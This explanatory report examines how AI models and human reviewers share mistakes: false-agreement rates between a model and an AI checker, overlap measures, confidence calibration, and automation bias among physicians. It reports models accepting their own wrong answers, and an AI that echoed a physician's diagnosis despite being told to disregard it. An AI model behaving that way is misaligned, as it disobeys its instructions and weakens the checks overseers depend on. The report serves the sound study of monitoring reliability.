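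AI and human mistakes overlap less when their causes affect only one side. A tired doctor may miss a diagnosis that would have been easy in the morning, but fatigue doesn't affect a model. A model may invent a reference, or change its answer when someone reorders the facts. Random errors on either side also reduce the correlation between AI and human mistakes.

Stronger models can solve many problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, and they generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong, and the paper found no single reason for its success.

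Improving a model can also make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Suppose an update to the hospital's model fixes 40 of the 60 errors that only the AI made, but none of the 15 that it shared with the clinicians. The model's error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.5%, while the share of its errors that clinicians get right falls from 80% to 57%. Patients are better off because the model makes fewer errors and no new ones, but the clinicians are less effective as checkers. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit after every major update.

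## Measuring how often different AI models make the same mistake

Having people check AI output is slow and expensive, so developers often have one AI model check another's output. The check fails when both models make the same mistake, because they agree and the mistake isn't flagged. How often that happens depends on how accurate the models are and how much their errors overlap.

### The false-agreement rate

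Suppose two models judge whether claims are true. The first model accepts a share *p*₁ of the false claims, and the second accepts a share *p*₂. The false-agreement rate is the share of false claims that both accept. Because *p*₁ and *p*₂ leave out errors on true claims, they can differ a lot from the models' overall error rates.

Accepting a false claim is an error, so this rate is the share of cases that both models get wrong, written *b* in the formula for error correlation. Applying that formula to the false claims, with ρ for the correlation, and solving it for *b* gives

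false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula to separate the effect of the models' error rates from the effect of the correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it gives these results:

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the 5% model's errors that the other model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
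| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If their error rates are 5% and 10%, false agreement can therefore reach at most 5%, and the correlation between their errors at most 0.69. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement about five times as common as it would be if the errors were independent.

A checker with less correlated errors isn't always better. If a developer replaces the 5% model with one that has a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.2, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 2.8%. The replacement would reduce false agreement only if its correlation were below about 0.16.

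Someone who relies on the models' agreement also needs to know what share of the accepted claims are false, which depends on how common false claims are among the claims being checked. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the models jointly accept 90% of true claims. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, the models will jointly accept 450 true claims and about 12 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted claims are false. If 900 of the 1,000 are false, they will jointly accept 90 true claims and about 22 false ones, so about 20% of the accepted claims are false.

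### Comparing measures of overlap

Researchers use several measures of how often two models make the same mistake on a multiple-choice test, because the result depends on whether two different wrong answers to a question count as the same mistake. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 60, each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on 20. They choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20, so they share 20 mistakes if any two wrong answers count and 12 if the answers must match.

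The simplest measure is how often the two models choose the same option when both are wrong, here 12 times out of 20, or 60%. If they picked wrong options at random, they would match a third of the time. This measure ignores matches on right answers, which would make any two accurate models look alike. But it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only one question out of 100 would score 100% if they chose the same option on that question.

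Error consistency compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often they would be if their errors were independent:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, the two models are right or wrong together on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Error consistency equals φ when the two models have the same error rate. Like φ, it treats two different wrong answers as a match.

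Goel and colleagues developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to correct this. It uses the same formula but counts how often the models give the same answer, which here is 72% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 for matching right answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ for matching wrong ones, or 52%. CAPA is then (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. If the models chose different options on all 20 questions they both got wrong, CAPA would fall to 0.17, while error consistency would stay at 0.52.

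CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their choices differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products.

| Measure | Correction for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers | Uses probabilities | Score in the example |
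|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | Leaves out questions that either model gets right | Yes | No | 60%, against 33% by chance |
| Error consistency | Subtracts the overlap expected from the two accuracies | No | No | 0.52 |
| CAPA | Subtracts the overlap expected from the two accuracies | Yes | Yes | 0.42 |

CAPA calculates chance agreement as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, but real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. They therefore estimate the chance of a match from other models' wrong answers to the same question. Before correcting for chance, their measure divides the number of matching wrong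 answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. In the example, that is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. If two models choose the same tempting wrong answer, that is weak evidence that they are unusually alike. But if one is checking the other's work, it will still miss the error, so someone choosing a checker also needs to know how often the two models make the same mistake before any baseline correction.

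### Studies of older models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often over 350 models made the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On the leaderboard of the AI platform Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

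Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even after controlling for whether they shared a company. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

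Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, a more capable checker will catch more errors because it is more accurate, but fewer than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. If a key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions and two models answer those three correctly, the test will record three shared errors. These hardly matter if each model has 40 recorded errors, but they are half the total if each has only six. Accurate models may also make most of their real errors on questions with a very tempting wrong option.

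Shared errors can distort the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This method overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key. It also underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever the key was wrong.

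AI models also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from other research, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Retests on newer models

The models in both 2025 studies date largely from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still share errors. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models from 20 providers, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They also measured how differently each pair of models writes, using replies to 100 unrelated prompts. Texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together, so they could compare the models' writing without judging what the replies meant.

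They then sorted the 703 pairs into five groups by this measure. The chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers, where 0 means no more overlap than chance, averaged 0.167 in the group whose models wrote most alike and 0.086 in the group whose models wrote least alike. Models that wrote differently shared fewer errors, but even the least similar group shared more than chance would produce.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.46 among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on a mixture of four benchmarks, and 0.38 on a harder test. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families (0.53 vs. 0.46 on the mixture and 0.40 vs. 0.38 on the harder test). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine AI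 judges, which meant the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Correlations between pairs can't show how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions in one of these two ways:

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

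In both patterns, each model gets two of the four questions wrong and each pair of models shares one error, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But pattern 1 has no question that all three models get wrong, while pattern 2 has one.

Chen measured how often 67 AI models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the same problem in a set of 330 competition mathematics problems. This happened on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about seven or eight. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also be due to errors in the answer key or the grading.

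The test format made a large difference. On 79 graduate-level science questions, the models never all got the same question wrong when it was multiple choice. When they had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions. A weak model can pick the right option by luck, and among dozens of models one usually will, so multiple-choice tests can make it look as if some model always knows the answer. However, models that all fail a written question may still give different wrong answers.

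On multiple-choice questions, models' errors become more alike as the models improve, but this trend may not hold for code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models had less overlap with other models in which tests they failed. Some of this effect may be arithmetic, because a program that fails two tests can share at most two failures with one that fails eight. The study also used mostly small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini.

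### Hard cases as a cause of shared errors

Two models' errors, like a person's and a model's, can overlap just because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument in the 1980s about separately written versions of a program. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs, and two versions fail independently of each other on any given input. If every input is equally hard, both will fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of inputs. If instead all the failures fall on the same tenth of the inputs, where each version fails 10% of the time, both will fail on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of inputs, ten times as often.

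In general, let θ be the chance that a version fails on a particular input. Then

share of inputs on which both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. It equals the rate at which models fail together minus the rate expected from their overall failure rates if their failures were independent.

Uneven difficulty also limits how much voting can help. In the example with equally hard inputs, a majority vote of three versions fails on 0.03% of inputs. When all the failures fall on the same tenth of the inputs, the vote fails on 0.28%, which is nine times as often but still much less than the 1% for a single version. If every version fails on the same 1% of inputs, voting doesn't help at all.

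Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied the same idea to AI models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They fitted a statistical model to data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied. In this model, each AI has an ability and each answer option has a difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the extra correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

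This doesn't prove that difficulty caused the overlap. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the AI models' answers, so a question counted as hard if most models got it wrong, even if a shared misconception caused their errors. When the analysis included only OpenAI models, their errors looked almost unrelated, because the statistical model attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Adding models from other companies made the correlation visible again. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed description of the questions can explain away any pattern of overlap.

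When two models make the same mistake, using one to check the other won't catch it, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A checker trained on different material may catch a misconception that both models learned from the same texts. If the question is too hard for models of that ability, the remedy is a stronger checker or more information about the case.

### Programs written independently

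Knight and Leveson (1986) found that 27 separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers were students at two universities who worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software. The researchers combined five such systems with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs.

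There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. For one condition, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

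The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. The researchers could calculate φ for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and 55% of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent system. Using a different agent system therefore reduced this overlap only slightly. The study covers a single specification with well-known geometric traps, so other programming tasks may produce less overlap.

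Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for trios that decided by majority vote. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which alone contributed 218 to the average of 387, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting could not help when two members of a trio made the same mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. Even so, 68% of the trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

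Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit on a wider range of tasks. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what they would have expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of the expected amount. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. They also inspected the code and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same underlying fault, so the overlap in failed tests may understate how similar the mistakes are.

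### Pairing models from different families

People who want an independent checker often choose a model from another family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this reduces false agreement in their 15 open-weight models. They used two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity.

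| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, the correlation was lower in mixed pairs than in same-family pairs, but false agreement hardly differed and was slightly higher in mixed pairs with the logistic probe. That may be because two families had only one model each. These models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% in both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probe, it was still 0.9 points lower in mixed pairs.

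The formula for false agreement shows why the benefit is so small. In the mass-mean results, excluding the two single-model families, pairing models from different families barely changed *p*₁*p*₂, which was about 5%, and reduced the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8%. False agreement therefore fell by only about one percentage point, while it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A developer would learn much more by testing the particular pair on cases with known answers than by checking whether the models belong to the same family.

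Greater accuracy reduced false agreement more. Reading the judgments with mass-mean probes, instead of taking the models' yes-or-no answers, cut it from 13.3% to 9.1% with the same share of claims accepted. Nearly all of this drop came from *p*₁*p*₂, the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation stayed close to 4%.

### Finding shared errors without reference answers

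Pairs of opposite claims can reveal some shared errors, as well as a lean, without reference answers. If two models both accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of such pairs the consistency floor, because the actual rate of false agreement can't be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of these, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions show that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are wrong but consistent, so we can't distinguish them from correct ones without a reference answer.

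The check works best on models that say yes too often. It revealed 71–98% of false agreement in the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. After the researchers raised the thresholds to correct this tendency, it revealed only 30–78% of the false agreement that remained. A model trained to give consistent answers would rarely contradict itself, so the check could find almost nothing even if that model shared many errors with its checker.

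A low consistency floor is therefore not evidence that agreement is reliable. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false, after the same correction for saying yes too often, even though the contradictions proved error rates of only 2–11%.

The researchers also trained a classifier on both models' internal activity to separate shared errors from true claims among the claims both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. On familiar datasets, probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones ranked the claims better, with an AUROC of 0.90. Using a more accurate judge was the best way to find the errors that two weak judges shared.

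## Why confident, shared errors get past reviewers

A person can still catch a mistake that two models share, but only by looking closely at the output that contains it. The argument that confident, shared errors will escape human review has four steps:

1. Reviewers have time to examine only some outputs closely.
2. They choose outputs that show a warning sign: the checker disagrees, the system expresses doubt, the answer looks implausible, or the topic is a known weak spot.
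3. A confident error that the checker also makes shows none of these signs.
4. Reviewers therefore accept it without a close look.

The argument doesn't apply when checking is easy enough to do every time. A test suite can run on every program, and a proof checker can go through every line of a proof, so nobody needs warning signs to decide what to check. Reviewers who also examine a random sample will find confident errors in it as often as the errors occur.

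Confidence and agreement also remove only two of the four warning signs. If a shop knows that its assistant misreads handwritten receipts and has a clerk recheck them all, the clerk will see the confident errors too. An answer that two models agree on may look absurd to someone who knows the subject. The argument is strongest for errors outside any known cluster, on subjects where the reviewer can't easily tell a right answer from one that only sounds right.

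### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker wrongly flags 10% of the 900 correct ones. People examine the flagged outputs and accept the rest.

| | Checker that misses 20 errors | Checker that misses 70 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Outputs accepted | 830 | 880 |
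| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 20 (2.4%) | 70 (8.0%) |

Without a checker, 10% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, so a checker that shares the system's blind spots and misses 70 errors hardly helps. It also raises fewer flags (120 instead of 170), which a manager could mistake for better work. For this reason, Amoei and colleagues warn hospitals against trying to maximise agreement.

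The checker's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. The checker that misses 20 errors judges 890 of the 1,000 outputs correctly. The one that misses 70 would also judge 890 correctly if it wrongly flagged only 40 correct outputs, but 7.5% of the outputs it accepted would be wrong.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors got past judges.

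Having a model solve the problem itself before it sees the proposed answer often fails to expose the error. On questions the models had already got wrong, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The researchers took two competing answers, identified a visible detail that would decide between them, and had the model report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

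### What confidence can tell a reviewer

Reviewers can gauge a model's confidence by asking it how sure it is, checking the probabilities its software reports for the words in its answer, or running it several times to see how often the answers agree.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, it is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. To help with that, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which AUROC measures.

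Even a well-calibrated model will make confident errors. If it gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 100 answers with 60% confidence, it will make about 50 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. A reviewer who reads only the less confident answers will miss more than half of the errors.

A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still useful for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3%). It tended to give those nine higher estimates than the others (AUROC 0.714), though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.351. Lower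 is better, and giving every problem a 10% chance would have scored about 0.093.

Some models do much better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined wrong answers from question-answering agents built on frontier models from six companies. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%), and below 50 for only 15. The 72% fell to about 50% after a provisional review of which answers were really wrong. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was between 90 and 100 for almost all answers, so a reviewer who looked for low confidence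 in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would have found little to examine.

Models can even be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to judge authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. With Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, sending the least confident answers to a person would have meant checking the ones less likely to be wrong. The models treated a writer's style as evidence of age, and a strong but misleading clue can plausibly cause both the error and the confidence.

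Word probabilities have a similar weakness. Althoubi found that with the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness when reasoning was off, but of error when it was on. He also tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked a different answer only 1.5% of the time, and 56.3% of those answers were right.

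### Why agreement across runs misses repeated errors

Repeated runs can reveal doubt that a model doesn't express, because a model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. With free text, the difficulty is that two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect answers that models make up. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates

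semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers name one city and two name another, the entropy is 0.67. If all five name the same city, it is 0, whether or not the city is right.

Semantic entropy works well on errors that vary, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes, but it measures uncertainty, not correctness. Althoubi cites a test by Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew 15 answers per question. Semantic entropy separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied, but only 0.46 when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. A score below 0.5 is almost inevitable for such repeated errors, because their entropy is close to zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look slightly less safe.

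Popular misconceptions cause the same problem, because models that have picked them up state them consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

How much this matters depends on how many errors repeat. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 members of a graduate computing class collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, running each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so about 71% of these errors occurred when at least 80% of runs agreed.

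GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with its majority answer wrong in 28% of the cases with high agreement. These models are old, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Althoubi reports that in one of Ding's checks, shuffling the options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Changing the order between runs would turn some of these repeated errors into visible disagreements.

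### Confident errors that other judges repeat

If confidence fails to flag an error, a different kind of judge might still disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this in September and October 2026 with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from fixed options and return probabilities without writing anything. Three language models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged the same essays, replies and conversations by the same criteria. The reference answers were human ratings.

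The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on them, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong rating. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%, which is high because it already allows for shared tendencies such as marking harshly. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Higher-priced models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

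Jev's confidence was still somewhat useful for finding its errors, which were more common among its less confident ratings on six of the seven sets (AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.70). But when Jev was wrong, the language models were most likely to repeat its rating if Jev was very confident. A review that starts with low-confidence ratings and then looks for disagreement would therefore miss most of these errors.

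The reference answers weaken this evidence. Six of the seven sets had several human raters per item, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those sets. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable ratings that all the AI judges shared. Only the other ten went against a unanimous human rating, too few to show how often AI judges share confident errors that are beyond dispute.

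### Physicians who see wrong advice

Human reviewers can judge a case for themselves, so they don't have to adopt an AI's confident errors. To see how often they do, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

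Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis. These differences are averages over all six cases. If the advice made no difference on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

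The trial had no group without AI, so the loss is relative to correct advice. It is unclear how much of it occurred because the wrong advice misled physicians and how much only because they didn't get the right answer from the AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

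In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a source supported it. This fits the warning-sign argument well, because whether these physicians resisted wrong advice depended largely on whether something looked wrong. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed to have support. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

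Trusting supported answers was reasonable. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. Relying on a sign that is usually reliable makes people more accurate overall, but it also makes them more likely to accept wrong answers that show it.

Experience gives reviewers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

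Other trials report little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in only 0.6% of readings. But this percentage includes all the readings in which the AI was right. The rate at which AI errors get past a reviewer is the rate among wrong suggestions, which must be higher.

A new warning sign may help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light showing the average rating that three other models from different families gave the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the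 researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and the three models may detect an inserted error more easily than one they would make themselves, so a shared error could still produce a green light.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

A warning sign can also disappear because the AI copies the person. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians wrote down their own diagnoses, then pasted them into the AI along with the case.

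Amoei and colleagues cite a later comparison of 29 randomly chosen cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. This happened even though the AI had been told to disregard the physician's answer in its own analysis. The overlap in recommended next steps was also higher when the AI answered second, at 52% compared with 24%.

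This kind of agreement has little value as a second opinion, since the AI might have confirmed a wrong diagnosis too. But the comparison was unplanned and used a small sample, and it counted matching diagnoses without measuring how many were wrong. The AI still helped overall. When it answered second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Letting the AI answer first has the opposite problem, because people lean towards its answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this effect in physicians as well as laypeople, and the raters in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer AI errors when they saw the model's suggestions. Disagreement remains a warning sign only if the person and the AI both answer before either sees the other's answer.

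### Rare errors

Wrong advice was common in these experiments. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the misled physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, in 12 of 40 cases in the mammogram experiment, and in about one in eight cases in the dermatology study. Reviewers of a good AI system may see errors in 1% of outputs or fewer, and people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

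The best-known evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from visual search. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely vanished when people could correct their last response, which suggested that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could make corrections. The effect is therefore real but depends on the task, and searching pictures is only indirect evidence about checking text or code.

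Warning signs also become less informative as errors become rarer. Suppose a warning sign appears on 60% of wrong outputs and 6% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers will see 60 justified warnings and 54 false alarms. If an improved system makes only 10 errors, they will see 6 justified warnings and about 59 false alarms. When reviewers learn that about nine in ten warnings are false, they may start to dismiss them and miss even the errors that show a warning sign.

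## Choosing and combining checkers

Reviewers mostly look where a warning sign appears, so the checker that examines the work before them matters a lot. A checker helps most when it doesn't share the cause of the error. Common checkers differ considerably in what they share with the model that did the work, called the author here.

| Checker | What it shares with the author |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same session | Its training and the whole conversation, including the reasoning that led to the error |
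| The same model in a fresh session | Its training |
| Another model of the same family | Much of the training data and methods |
| A model from another developer | Much of the public text that both learned from |
| A program that runs tests | The specification, and any misreading of it if the author also wrote the tests |
| A person | Some misconceptions, and the author's answer if the person has already seen it |

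Any of these checkers may also do badly on the cases that the author found hard.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to ask a model, in the same conversation, whether its answer is right. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in text from somebody else. Its "blind spot" is roughly the share of errors that a model corrects in other people's text but leaves in its own. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models, and found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but rarely did so without the prompt.

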